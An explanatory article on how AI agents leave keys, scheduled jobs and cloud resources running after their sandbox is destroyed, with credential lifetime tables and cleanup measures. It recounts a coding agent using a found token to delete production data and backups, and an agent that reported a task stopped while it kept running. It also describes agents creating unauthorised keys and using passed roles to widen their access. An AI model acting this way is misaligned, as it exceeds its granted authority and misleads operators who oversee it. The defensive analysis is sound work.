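# AI agents that outlast their sandbox: persistent keys, scheduled jobs and cloud services left running

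## What ends with a sandbox and what does not

An AI agent consists of a language model and an agent loop, a program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions it returns. Many of those actions are shell commands, which operators commonly run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and processes. When the session ends, the operator's platform destroys the sandbox along with its files and processes, a step called teardown. Teardown does not remove what the agent created on other machines with the passwords and keys it held. An access key, a scheduled job or a server that the agent ordered from a cloud provider can keep working for hours or years. A leftover is anything an agent created or obtained that still works after teardown.

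Suppose a developer gives an agent a 30-minute sandbox and asks it to set up a sales report. At minute 12, the agent requests a new access key from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. At minute 20, it schedules the report job to run on AWS every night at 2 a.m. The platform destroys the container at minute 30, but AWS still runs the job at 2 a.m.

Nothing has malfunctioned. The sandbox is one computer, or a walled-off part of one, and the job was never on it. The agent reached the provider with a credential, a secret that a program uses to sign its requests so that the provider can check who sent them. The credential belongs to an identity, which is an entry in the provider's records, such as a user, to which an administrator has attached permissions. That entry usually exists before the session starts and remains after it ends. The requests went to the provider's control plane,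 the management service that stores customers' orders for machines, schedules and keys and carries them out. In AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane is the set of interfaces that create, read, update, delete and list resources. The data plane does the daily work, such as running a machine or reading and writing stored files.

The fields in a request determine what the control plane can record about it. AWS's *CreateAccessKey*, which creates a key, has one parameter of its own, the name of the user who will own the key. It is optional because AWS can infer the user from the key that signed the request. The new key is active from the start, and the request has no field for an expiry date. To schedule the nightly job with AWS's *CreateSchedule*, the caller must supply a name, a timing expression, a time window and a target to start; an end date is optional. Neither request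 has a field for the sandbox or the session. The agent could write the name of its run in the schedule's free-text description, but the description doesn't affect when the schedule ends.

### Teardown step by step

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandbox system that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek uses to train agents. The caller sets a lifetime policy when it creates a sandbox. Files, installed packages and running services then persist from one command to the next until someone stops the sandbox or its time-to-live runs out.

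When a sandbox shuts down, all its processes end together. A Linux container normally has its own PID namespace, a private numbering of processes that starts at 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, including background programs (Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*). Shutting down a virtual machine has the same effect because the entire guest system stops. The memory returns to the host. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that teardown released nearly all of a sandbox's memory in *TenonAgent*, a system that destroys idle sandboxes and rebuilds them on demand. The container's files disappear too, unless they are on storage mounted from outside, and so do its network address and open connections. A remote service may then drop a half-finished upload, but it will not undo an order it has already accepted.

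Teardown destroys any copy of an access key's secret string that the agent saved in a local file, but the provider's record still marks the key as active. AWS reveals the secret only when the key is created, so if the file was the only copy, the key remains valid but nobody can use it. Often there is another copy, though. Agent platforms commonly keep the conversation in a controller outside the sandbox, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and if a command printed the secret on the screen, it may now be part of that conversation. An administrator can't tell from the provider's list of keys whether a copy of the secret survives.

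A nightly job that an agent schedules with a cloud provider keeps running after the sandbox ends. The scheduler stores the job's definition in its own storage, and the provider starts each run under an execution role, an identity separate from that of whoever created the job.

### Why the operating system can clean up after itself

Operating systems have long had a version of this problem, because a program can start a background process and then exit, leaving an orphan that something else has to find. The Linux service manager systemd tracks these processes by keeping all the processes of a service in one control group, which child processes join automatically. When an administrator stops the service, systemd by default kills whatever remains in the group. *systemd.kill(5)* advises against the settings that kill only the main process or none, because processes then "escape the service manager's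 lifecycle" and keep running while the service is considered stopped. PID namespaces are stricter. A process's namespace is set when the process is created and can never change, and process 1 of that namespace normally becomes the parent of any orphan.

Some coding agents track their background tasks more loosely. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three command-line agents handle such tasks, using fresh containers and five runs per agent. Anthropic's Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task and deleted it from its task list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped its task cleanly by sending an interrupt to the task's terminal. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its task ids referred to a wrapper shell. The stray Claude Code process had become a child of the container's process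 1, so destroying the container would still have killed it. The paper's open problems include the lack of a task id that covers a process and all its descendants, and the lack of a definition of rollback for effects that have already left the sandbox, such as the nightly job.

No container encloses the resources an agent creates at a cloud provider. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the point where a session's operations reach the provider, when "their scope is lost" and they become individual calls. The caller still has the purpose of those calls, but the provider has nothing that links the account's shared state to it. In the example, one session created the key and the schedule eight minutes apart, and they now sit in two services with no link between them. Li, Liu and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer in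 front of the provider that labels each resource with its owner and the history of intentions behind it. They designed it to stop concurrent agents from undoing each other's work, and they have only preliminary results, on a workload for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Still, such labels would in effect give the cloud a membership list like the kernel's.

Cloud services are designed to keep running after the session that created them ends. People rent cloud machines so that their work stays up after they close their laptops, and a database that disappeared when its creator disconnected would be useless. But the creator may now be an AI agent in a sandbox. An engineer who sets up a nightly job will probably be around next week to answer for it, while a 30-minute sandbox will be gone.

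### One session, several clocks

The example treats the end of the session as a single moment. In actual sandbox products it can be several.

In Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, an application addresses a sandbox by an ID such as "user-123". Cloudflare may stop the container behind that ID after an idle period, or replace it after a failure or a software deployment. Either way, the container's processes, terminals and local files are lost. The ID and its coordinating object remain, and the next command under that ID may start a new container. An operator who counts sessions by ID could therefore count five successive containers as one long session.

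Zhang and colleagues designed TenonAgent to do something similar. They define the agent by its controller state and durable workspace, so the sandbox can disappear between two actions without ending the agent. Before removing the sandbox, the system checks that no state the agent still needs exists only in a running process or an open connection. If any check fails, it keeps the sandbox. These checks protect the agent's ability to resume, but a successful resume does not show whether the agent has left something running elsewhere.

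Storage can outlast a sandbox. Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running containers on clusters of machines, supports two arrangements that differ by a few lines of configuration. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* recommends the stateful one for work that must survive a pause. An administrator creates a claim on a disk beforehand, and the sandbox refers to it by name. Deleting the sandbox detaches the disk but keeps the data, and deleting the disk takes a separate command. In the ephemeral arrangement, the sandbox's definition contains the claim, so deleting the sandbox also destroys the disk. A provider can therefore make an object end with its sandbox when the object is part of the sandbox's definition, but the nightly job was not tied to its sandbox in this way.

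Sometimes the sandbox itself is not torn down. TanStack, a maker of software libraries for web developers, lets an agent's run continue after the user's browser disconnects, and lets developers limit how long such a run may last. A clean-up function checks the time since the disconnection against this limit, but the library does not schedule that function. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention* says that unless the developer schedules it, the limit "is enforced by nothing", so the agent keeps using tokens and the sandbox keeps costing money. Even with a schedule, the limit is approximate. If the limit is 30 minutes and the function runs every 30 minutes, a run that is just under the limit at one check continues until the next, and can last almost an hour after its user disconnects.

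The sweep can also miss some sandboxes. If the request to destroy a sandbox fails, no later sweep tries again, because the run already counts as finished and is no longer on the list that sweeps read. If someone deletes a run's record before any sweep has seen it, the library can no longer identify the sandbox. TanStack recommends an idle timeout on the provider's side as a backstop.

Scheduled tasks can also return when a saved session is resumed. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there when Li and colleagues resumed the session, although it did not run in the non-interactive mode they used.

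### Excess lifetime

With so many possible endings it helps to have one number. The excess lifetime of a leftover is the time between teardown and the moment the leftover stops working:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(t_{\text{expiry}},\, t_{\text{revocation}},\, t_{\text{deletion}}) - t_{\text{teardown}}\bigr)$$

Expiry is the end time, if any, that the provider set when it issued the credential. Revocation counts from when services start refusing the credential, which may be later than when an administrator revoked it. An event that never happens counts as infinitely late. Anything that stopped working before the sandbox did counts as zero.

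Suppose a sandbox is torn down at 14:30. A temporary credential issued at 14:10 for one hour expires at 15:10, so its excess lifetime is 40 minutes. An access key with no expiry has an excess lifetime of nine days if an administrator finds and deletes it nine days after teardown, and no upper bound if nobody finds it.

Each object has its own excess lifetime. If a session leaves behind a key and a schedule, deleting the key does not delete the schedule, so the operator has to remove both. A long excess lifetime does not imply much danger. An empty storage folder that lasts a year may matter less than an administrator's key that lasts an hour.

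Teardown time also has to be chosen carefully. If a platform swaps containers mid-session, it makes sense to use the time when the last one is destroyed, since the agent's work continues through the swaps. TanStack's unswept run is harder to handle because its container is never torn down, so nothing the agent made can accumulate excess lifetime. An operator who is slow to destroy sandboxes would therefore look good by this measure. Recording each session's planned end alongside its actual end exposes the delay.

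### Requested, forgotten and unauthorised leftovers

The nightly job is a requested leftover, because the developer in the example wanted it and the task would have failed if the report had stopped when the sandbox did. The access key may be a forgotten leftover, which the agent created to test the report and nobody removed afterwards. If nobody with authority over the account asked for a key or permitted one, it is unauthorised. Calling it unauthorised doesn't imply a motive, since the agent may simply have misread its instructions.

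The control plane stores the same kind of record whether a leftover was forgotten or unauthorised, and a leftover key works equally well either way. The operator can tell which it is only from the developer's instructions and the session logs. Automatic deletion is enough for a forgotten leftover, but an unauthorised one calls for an investigation. The operator has to disable it, keep the evidence, look for anything else the same session created, and withdraw the permission that made it possible.

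An automatic clean-up must spare leftovers that someone requested, but these can become risky over time. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) use the term "authority persistence" for credentials or permissions that remain after the original interaction. They argue that durable permissions carry a different kind of risk from durable memory. A scheduled agent that can keep changing live systems may face new policies, rely on outdated assumptions or affect people it did not affect at first. Zhu and Cai want explicit conditions for renewal and a way to revoke the permission. A lease, which lapses unless someone renews it, is one way to provide both. Without such a mechanism, a requested job can be forgotten when its owner changes teams, and the provider's record will not show that this has happened.

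A single session can easily leave more than one kind of resource behind. The developer who asked for a nightly report plainly authorised a schedule, and arguably a narrow credential for reading the sales data. It is hard to argue that the request also covered a new key with administrator rights, even if the agent created it to get the report working.

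## How long keys and tokens keep working

The access key in the example has no expiry date. The agent may have created it using a credential that expired within an hour, and an operator who checked only that credential would have expected the agent's access to end when it expired. How long a credential works depends mostly on its type and on what a service checks when someone uses it.

### Types of credential and what ends them

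AWS issues long-lived access keys to users, and each key consists of an ID and a secret. The holder signs each request with the secret, and AWS uses the ID to check the signature. AWS says these keys "never expire", so a key works until someone disables or deletes it. Each user can have at most two, according to AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*, so administrators have no more than two keys per user to check. The IDs of long-lived keys begin with AKIA and those of temporary keys with ASIA, so administrators can tell from a log entry which kind was used to sign a request.

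Google Cloud's equivalent is the service account key, which by default has no expiry date. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person, and it can have up to ten keys. Each key is the private half of a key pair, and Google stores only the public half.

Temporary credentials expire automatically. AWS, for example, issues them when a program assumes a role, which is an identity that others can take on for a limited time. These credentials include a session token that records when they expire. Google and Microsoft issue access tokens, which a program presents with each request. Most of these tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. Google Cloud's *Token types* describes one exception, a token that an AI agent can have bound to a certificate. A copy of a bound token is useless outside the sandbox unless the certificate's private key has also left it.

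A program can send a refresh token to the sign-in service to get a new access token without the user signing in again. In Microsoft Entra, the sign-in service for Microsoft's cloud and office products, a refresh token lasts 90 days, or 24 hours for an app that runs entirely in a web page. Each exchange also returns a new refresh token. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* lists the 90 days as a limit on inactivity and gives the maximum age as "until-revoked", so a program that makes one exchange a month can keep its access for years. The exchange doesn't cancel the old refresh token. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* makes the program responsible for deleting its copy, but any copy an agent has printed in a log still works.

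Changing a user's password may not revoke all of their refresh tokens. When Entra users change their own passwords, Entra revokes the refresh tokens that came from a password sign-in. It keeps tokens from other sign-in methods and tokens issued to applications that have their own secret, such as server programs. Entra doesn't revoke any refresh tokens when a password expires. To end all of a user's refresh tokens, someone has to revoke them explicitly.

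SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines and transferring code, uses key pairs that users can generate themselves. The user keeps the private half and the service stores the public half. At each connection, the user's program proves that it has the private half, and the service checks that proof against the public half. Deleting the public half from the service disables the key. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, a user's SSH key belongs to a personal account, while a deploy key belongs to one repository (a project's store of code). GitHub deletes a user's SSH key after a year without use but lists no such rule for deploy keys, and GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* lists their lack of an expiry date as a drawback. GitHub acknowledged in GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024) that deploy keys are also hard to track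 because they exist outside any user's account.

A program uses a model API key to call a hosted language model and charge the use to an account. The agent loop needs one, so there is usually a key somewhere near an agent. Companies handle expiry differently. For *Keys That Never Die*, the company Identra checked the documentation of 19 platforms and found no expiry mechanism for OpenAI's keys in the official material it could access. Anthropic makes customers choose an expiry when they create a key, but one of the choices is "Never".

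### Signature checks and look-ups

If an administrator disables a misbehaving agent's account at 15:00, its access token may stop working immediately or an hour later, depending on how services check the token.

A self-contained token includes the identity it represents, its permissions and its expiry time. The issuer signs this information with a private key, and any service can check the signature with the matching public key. The service reads the expiry time from the token and never contacts the issuer, so it can accept the token until that time even if the account no longer exists. A reference token is a string that contains none of this information. The service has to look up the token with the issuer, which can report that it is no longer valid.

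Entra's access tokens are self-contained, so a service can accept one without checking with Entra that it is still valid. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security firm ERNW, reports that a token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Checking the token on every request would close this gap, but Microsoft considers the extra calls too much overhead at its scale. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

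Microsoft settled on a method called continuous access evaluation. Entra notifies services when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens, and the services then refuse tokens that would otherwise still be valid. The security firm ERNW tested how many services take part and published the results on its blog, Insinuator. The testers requested tokens for every Microsoft service they could reach and looked for the marker that shows support. They got 780 tokens, 40 of which were encrypted and unreadable. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. It was missing from tokens for Azure Resource Manager, the control plane of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and for Azure's storage and secrets vault, all of which an agent that builds things in Azure works with. ERNW sells security assessments of Entra, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but it describes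 its test in enough detail for others to repeat the count.

Where the method worked, SharePoint and Teams mostly refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while the mail service Exchange often took up to five minutes. These times are rough because they come from three measurements for each combination of service and event. Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

A program gets a revocable token only if it asks for one, and Insinuator found that Microsoft's own programs regularly failed to ask. Microsoft lets revocable tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on revocation, though only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens that lasted that long. If none of the listed events occurs, a 28-hour token outlasts an ordinary one by more than a day.

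A token's format doesn't reliably show whether anyone can stop it. Google's service account tokens are opaque strings, and Google offers an interface for looking them up, but nobody can revoke them before they expire. Its agent tokens can't be revoked early either, and Google offers no way to look them up. Of the access tokens that Google Cloud lists, only those of human users can be revoked, though an administrator can still remove the permissions of the service account behind a token. AWS access keys depend on signatures, but AWS needs the key's record to check a signature, so it can refuse a key that someone has disabled. Even self-contained tokens sometimes fail early. The researcher Fabian Bader, whose earlier tests Insinuator describes, found that Microsoft Graph, a shared interface to Microsoft's services, rejected some ordinary tokens after an administrator had disabled or deleted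 the account.

### Documented lifetimes

The lifetimes below were documented as of December 2026. They come from AWS's documentation, including *Methods to assume a role*; Google Cloud's pages on tokens and its *Restrict IAM service account usage*; Microsoft's pages on Entra; and GitHub's list of credential types and its *Token expiration and revocation*.

| Provider | Credential | Default life | Longest life |
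|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Access key | No expiry | No expiry |
| AWS | Role credential | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the role allows it |
| AWS | Role credential obtained through another role | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS | Session or federation token for a user | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Google Cloud | Service account key | No expiry | No expiry, unless a policy sets 1 hour to 90 days |
| Google Cloud | Service account access token | 1 hour | 12 hours, if a policy allows it |
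| Google Cloud | User access token | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Microsoft Entra | Access token | 60–90 minutes | Just under 24 hours by policy; 28 hours with continuous access evaluation |
| Microsoft Entra | Refresh token | 90 days without use | Until revoked |
| GitHub | Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen by the user | 1 year, or no expiry |
| GitHub | App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour |
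| GitHub | App user token | 8 hours | No expiry, if the app's owner chooses it |
| GitHub | App refresh token | 6 months | 6 months |
| GitHub | Deploy key | No expiry | No expiry |
| GitHub | Token for an automated job | Length of the job | Length of the job |

Kubernetes, the open-source system behind Google Kubernetes Engine, also issues tokens. A program outside Google Cloud can exchange one for a Google token, which expires when the Kubernetes token does.

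The GitHub job token at the bottom of the table comes closest to what an agent operator would want. GitHub creates it when the job starts, and it expires when the job completes, so its excess lifetime is zero if the sandbox and the job end together.

An organisation can shorten some of these lifetimes, but the settings have limits. Entra allows access tokens as short as ten minutes, but a policy for the whole organisation overrides one for a single application, so an operator who sets ten minutes for an agent's application may get the organisation's longer lifetime. Google's expiry policy for service account keys applies only to keys created after someone turns it on. Google advises against using expiring keys in production systems, where an expired key could cause an outage, and recommends keys without expiry that administrators replace regularly. This doesn't work for forgotten keys, because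 they have no owner to replace them.

### The longest life in the chain

The table gives the life of each credential by itself, which understates what some of them can do. A credential can outlast its own expiry date through the things it creates. Its real reach is the longest life of anything that its holder may create with it, directly or through a chain of further credentials:

$$R(c) = \max\Bigl(t_{\text{expiry}}(c),\ \max_{d \in D(c)} R(d)\Bigr)$$

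The reach $R(c)$ of a credential $c$ is the latest time at which $c$, or anything descended from it, can still work if nobody intervenes. $D(c)$ is the set of things $c$'s permissions allow its holder to create. If $c$ can't create anything, its reach is its own expiry time. If $c$ or anything descended from it has no expiry, or if one of these credentials can keep replacing itself with a fresh copy, the reach is infinite.

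If a sandbox lasts 30 minutes and the provider issues a 60-minute credential at the start, a credential that can create nothing has an excess lifetime of 30 minutes. If it can create one further credential that lasts an hour and can create nothing itself, someone with a surviving copy of the first could use it just before minute 60. The second would then last until minute 120, which is 90 minutes after teardown. If the first credential can create a Google service account key under a 90-day policy, the excess lifetime can reach a little over 90 days. If it can create an AWS access key, the excess lifetime has no limit. The first credential's expiry date is the same in all four cases, and only its permissions differ.

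An operator therefore has to look for permissions that let an agent create credentials. On AWS, these include permission to create access keys. On Google Cloud, the permission is to create a service account key or to upload a public key for an account. If the agent uploads a public key, Google never sees the private key. On GitHub, "Administration" permission with write access to a repository is enough to add a deploy key. Permission to start machines or jobs also extends an agent's access, because AWS supplies many of them with temporary credentials and keeps renewing those credentials.

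Deploy keys show how much depends on what a provider does with the descendants. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* sets out which ones GitHub removes along with the credential that created them:

| How the deploy key came about | What happens to the first credential | What happens to the deploy key |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | User deletes it | GitHub deletes the key |
| Personal access token | User regenerates it | The key keeps working |
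| OAuth app token | Someone revokes it | GitHub deletes the key |
| GitHub App user token | Someone revokes it | The key keeps working |
| GitHub App installation token | Someone uninstalls or deletes the app | The key keeps working |

GitHub recommends GitHub Apps, which let outside software act on GitHub, as more secure than deploy keys, and an app's installation token expires after an hour. But if the app has the administration permission, an agent can use the token to add a deploy key with no expiry date, and that key keeps working even if the organisation removes the app. Similarly, when an organisation's owner revokes a fine-grained personal access token, SSH keys created with it keep working.

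Providers prevent some credentials from starting such chains. AWS federation tokens can't call the identity service, which creates keys, from a program or the command line, and they can't obtain further temporary credentials. But their holders can sign in to the AWS web console, where the restriction on calling the identity service doesn't apply. AWS session tokens can't call the identity service unless the request for them included a code from a second sign-in device. They can still assume a role, and role credentials have no general bar on creating keys. An operator who checked only the session token would miss this route, so the check has to cover every step of the chain.

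It also matters whether a credential's holder can renew it. Google prohibits a service account from using one short-lived token to obtain the next, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could refresh it indefinitely. The rule covers a single account, so it offers little protection if an administrator lets two service accounts issue tokens for each other. AWS limits a role credential to one hour if the program obtained it through another role, but the limit applies to each credential separately. If an administrator allows a role's holder to assume the same role again, the holder can keep obtaining new one-hour credentials.

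When an app runs in a web page, its first refresh token from Microsoft Entra lasts 24 hours, and each refresh token renewed from it keeps the same end time. The app therefore has to go back to the sign-in page after a day, however many times it renews. Entra's other refresh tokens don't inherit their end time this way.

### Why a signing key is worse than a token

Anyone who holds a Google service account key can use it to create access tokens. They write a short message naming the service account, the service to call and an expiry time up to an hour ahead, then sign it with the key to make a working token. No one can revoke the token, and because it can be made offline, Google has no record of it until someone uses it and administrators have no list of tokens to check.

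Suppose an operator discovers at 15:00 that a copy of an access token has left the sandbox, and the token expires at 15:40. If only the token got out, the access ends at 15:40. If the signing key also got out, its holder can make another token at 15:40 and another an hour later. The operator then has to delete the key, because its holder can replace any token that expires or is revoked.

Deleting a service account key prevents its holder from getting new tokens, but tokens already obtained may keep working. While the key exists, the holder can exchange a message signed with it for an ordinary service account access token, which Google issues and can't revoke. A token obtained just before the deletion works for another hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the organisation permits longer tokens.

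Someone with a signing key can make new tokens themselves, whereas someone with a refresh token has to request each new token from the issuer, which can refuse. A copy of a service account key lets someone impersonate that one account. The worst key to have copied is the issuer's own signing key, because services accept its signature for every identity the issuer serves, so whoever has the copy could impersonate any of them. For the key pairs that Google manages itself, it never gives customers access to the private keys, and it replaces the keys regularly.

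When an issuer replaces its key, the change takes time to reach services, because they often keep a local copy of the public key. Google recommends keeping this copy for at most 24 hours. A service that follows this advice could still accept signatures from a withdrawn key for most of a day.

### Old keys in practice

How long a key lasts depends a lot on the platform's defaults. Identra's audit of 20 credential configurations found no documented default expiry for GitHub's classic personal access tokens, for tokens from the cloud provider DigitalOcean, or for those from Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images. The video service Zoom issues access tokens that last an hour, but a program gets them with a client secret that has no documented lifetime. An inventory that listed only the access tokens would make Zoom look safer than it is. Identra examined platforms' documentation, not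 customers' accounts, so its audit can't show how many old keys are still valid.

Counts of leaked secrets also don't show how many still work. Kaplan writes in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data* that millions of secrets leak into public code repositories each year, many of them long-lived. Kaplan works for Aembit, which sells access management, and gives no method for the figure and no number for the secrets that still work. Some won't work, because GitHub automatically revokes its own access tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository. Keys in private files or sandbox logs aren't revoked this way.

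Kaplan recounts an incident involving a key of this sort. A coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, when it ran into a credential error. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume with customers' bookings, along with the backups. The data has since been recovered. Someone had created the token for administrative work, and it still worked when the agent found it. So a forgotten key is a risk even if the session that left it behind was harmless, because a later agent may find it and use it for something else.

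Research on agents has paid little attention to how long keys and tokens keep working. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, such as memories, task lists, permissions and credentials. It found that the literature usually treats credentials as configuration that an engineer sets up once, rather than as state with a lifecycle. Almost none of the works dealt with retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses, or with tracing which credential had permitted which action. Permissions and authority came up in 72 of the 435, and 27 had any mechanism for undoing what an agent had done. The survey describes its collection as a scoped map rather than a census, so the exact shares matter less than the fact that few works covered these topics.

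One of the few exceptions in the survey treats a user's stated intent as a session policy that can reduce a credential's authority but never expand it. Applied to lifetimes, the same principle would forbid a credential from creating anything that outlives it, as Microsoft already does with the refresh tokens of web-page apps. Another exception, ACR-Fence, deals with agents that resume from a saved checkpoint. A resumed agent may repeat its earlier requests in slightly different words, so the outside service treats them as new, and the agent can reuse a spent permission. If one of those requests creates an access key, the account may then contain two keys, while the agent's restored history mentions only one.

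## Scheduled jobs and event triggers

The nightly sales report doesn't depend on the access key the agent left behind, because AWS gives the job new credentials each night until someone removes it. Jobs that start in response to an event, such as the arrival of a file, work in much the same way. A trigger is the stored rule that starts a job at a set time or when an event occurs.

### From creation to the hundredth run

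Suppose the agent builds the report job on AWS Lambda, a "serverless" service that runs a customer's code on request while AWS manages the machines. The agent uploads the code as a Lambda function, then uses EventBridge Scheduler, AWS's timing service, to create a schedule with the function as its target.

The schedule and the function each need an execution role. The scheduler's role lets it call the function, as AWS's *Setting up Amazon EventBridge Scheduler* explains, and the function's role lets the code read the sales data. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. According to AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*, the function's trust policy must name Lambda. The scheduler's must likewise name the scheduler, but neither policy has to name the agent.

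At 2 a.m., with the sandbox long gone, the job runs like this:

1. The scheduler assumes its role and calls the function.
2. Lambda prepares an isolated environment, downloads the code into it and starts it up.
3. Lambda assumes the function's role, which gives the code temporary credentials.
4. The code reads the sales data and writes the report. By default a run can last up to 15 minutes.
5. Lambda freezes the environment, keeps it for a while in case another call comes, and then destroys it.

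The code contains no key because the role supplies the credentials, according to AWS's *Load credentials for a Node.js Lambda function*. This is good practice because it prevents keys from leaking through the code.

A scheduled job may reuse the environment from an earlier run. AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* says Lambda ends environments every few hours, so a nightly job will normally get a new one, but a job that runs every ten minutes may get the same one several times. When that happens, temporary files from earlier runs are still there, and any background process that was unfinished when the last run ended resumes. AWS also offers durable functions, which can pause and continue from a checkpoint for up to a year.

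If the platform destroyed the sandbox at 14:30 on 1 March, the first run is at 2 a.m. on 2 March and the hundredth is at 2 a.m. on 9 June. By then the job's excess lifetime is more than 99 days. If each run takes two minutes, the job has run for only 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, and someone who checked for running code at a random moment would have had about a 0.14% chance of seeing it. No run lasts long and no credential gets old, so the only lasting evidence is in the stored definitions and the logs. To find the job, an operator has to list the schedules and functions.

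The job needs all of its parts, so it stops working when the first of them goes:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min(t_{\text{schedule}},\ t_{\text{function}},\ t_{\text{roles}})$$

Each term is the time when that part expires or someone removes it. None of the parts in the example has an end date, so the job has none either. An operator can stop the reports by deleting any one part, but the others remain. For instance, if the operator deletes only the function, the schedule keeps firing at a target that no longer exists.

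### The permission to attach a role

The agent needed a permission called PassRole to give the function a role. AWS checks this permission when someone assigns a role to a service. For most services this happens once, during setup, and the service can then assume the role whenever it needs to. The job therefore keeps its role even if an administrator later removes PassRole from the agent's identity.

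The role can have more permissions than the person or agent who attached it. In AWS's own example, a user called Alice isn't allowed to do anything in S3, AWS's file storage service. If Alice can pass a role that has access to S3, the service can work in S3 on Alice's behalf. An agent that can write the job's code is in an even stronger position than Alice, because it also decides what the service does with the role. What an agent $a$ can bring about is therefore wider than its own permissions $P(a)$:

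$$E(a) = P(a) \cup \bigcup_{r \in \text{Pass}(a)} P(r)$$

Here $\text{Pass}(a)$ is the set of roles that the agent may attach to a job it controls and that the service running the job may assume. Suppose an agent can create functions and read sales figures but can't access customer records. If it may pass any role in the account, and one of those roles is meant for database administration, the agent could create a job that deletes the customer records every night. An operator who checked only the agent's own permissions would wrongly conclude that it had no way to delete them.

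The role that Lambda's web console creates by default can do little more than write logs. Excess permissions usually come from an existing role or one that a developer made too broad while testing. AWS acknowledges that developers sometimes do this and advises them to reduce the role's permissions before the function goes into production.

Administrators can restrict PassRole to named roles and to particular services. In most cases, AWS recommends against allowing every role, because of the risk of "unintended privilege escalation". It also warns that restricting PassRole by the labels on roles doesn't work reliably.

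PassRole leaves no log entry of its own because it is a permission, not a request. To find out which role a job received, an investigator has to check the log entry for the request that created or changed the job, such as CreateFunction for a Lambda function.

Restricting PassRole doesn't control every trigger. AWS doesn't require PassRole to create an event rule that starts a Lambda function, because the function has its own policy on who may call it. An agent without PassRole might therefore be unable to give new code a powerful role, but still able to add a trigger to a function that already has such a role, if the function's policy allows it.

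### Other triggers and the identities behind them

A queue holds messages until a program collects them. When a queue or a data stream triggers a Lambda function, AWS uses the function's own execution role to read the events. The function may sit idle for months and then run a thousand times in an hour, so its past activity is a poor guide to whether it can still be triggered.

With a webhook, an outside system starts the job by sending a web request to a fixed address. The request often has to include a secret token, in which case an operator has to remove both the trigger and the calling system's copy of the token.

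A Kubernetes CronJob is a schedule stored in the cluster. At each scheduled time, the cluster starts new containers under the service account named in the job's definition, which has no field for an end date. By default, the cluster keeps records of only the last three successful runs and the last failed one, so a job that has run 100 times appears to have run about four times.

Software teams also schedule workflows, which are automated jobs such as tests that run on a repository's code. GitHub stores the timetable in a file in the repository and runs the latest version of the code on the main branch. It associates each scheduled workflow with a user, called the actor. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, removing the actor from the organisation doesn't stop the workflow, because whether it runs depends on the status of the actor's account. If a company manages its employees'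 GitHub accounts centrally, it can stop the workflow by closing the actor's account.

AI companies have also built scheduling into their agents. A cloud scheduled task in Anthropic's Claude Code consists of a saved prompt, one or more repositories, and connectors, which are links to services such as Slack. It can start at set times, on a web request or after a GitHub event. Each run normally opens a new agent session on Anthropic's machines, and everything the agent does through the user's linked accounts appears under the user's name. The task includes all the user's connectors unless the user removes them, so a task to summarise bug reports may also be able to post messages. Anthropic still labels the feature a research preview.

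According to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, ChatGPT users can create a scheduled task by telling ChatGPT in a chat what to repeat and when. Tasks can use connected apps such as Gmail, and some start in response to events in those apps. OpenAI says a task may pause if it reaches an action that needs approval.

| Arrangement | What starts it | Identity it runs under | What ends it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
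| AWS schedule with a function | Clock | Execution role | Nothing |
| AWS function on a queue or stream | New message or record | Execution role | Nothing, though AWS breaks some loops |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Clock | Service account | Nothing |
| GitHub scheduled workflow | Clock | Job token, with a user as actor | 60 days without repository activity, in public repositories only |
| Claude Code cloud task | Clock, web request or GitHub event | User's linked accounts | 72 hours without a needed GitHub connection |
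| Claude Code loop in a session | Clock, or a delay the agent chooses | The open session | End of the session, or seven days |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | Clock or app event | User's account and connected apps | May pause after inactivity |

### Stopping conditions

AWS's *create_schedule* says that a schedule can have an optional end date, after which it stops running. The creator can also set the schedule to be deleted once it finishes, but this setting is off by default and easy to misread. AWS's *Deleting a schedule in EventBridge Scheduler* explains that a recurring schedule finishes with the last run before its end date. Without an end date, it never finishes and AWS never deletes it, so turning on automatic deletion alone would not have stopped the nightly report.

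Quotas also help few account owners notice a forgotten nightly job. The default limit is one million schedules per account, according to AWS's *Automatically delete schedules upon completion with Amazon EventBridge Scheduler*, although finished schedules count towards it until someone deletes them.

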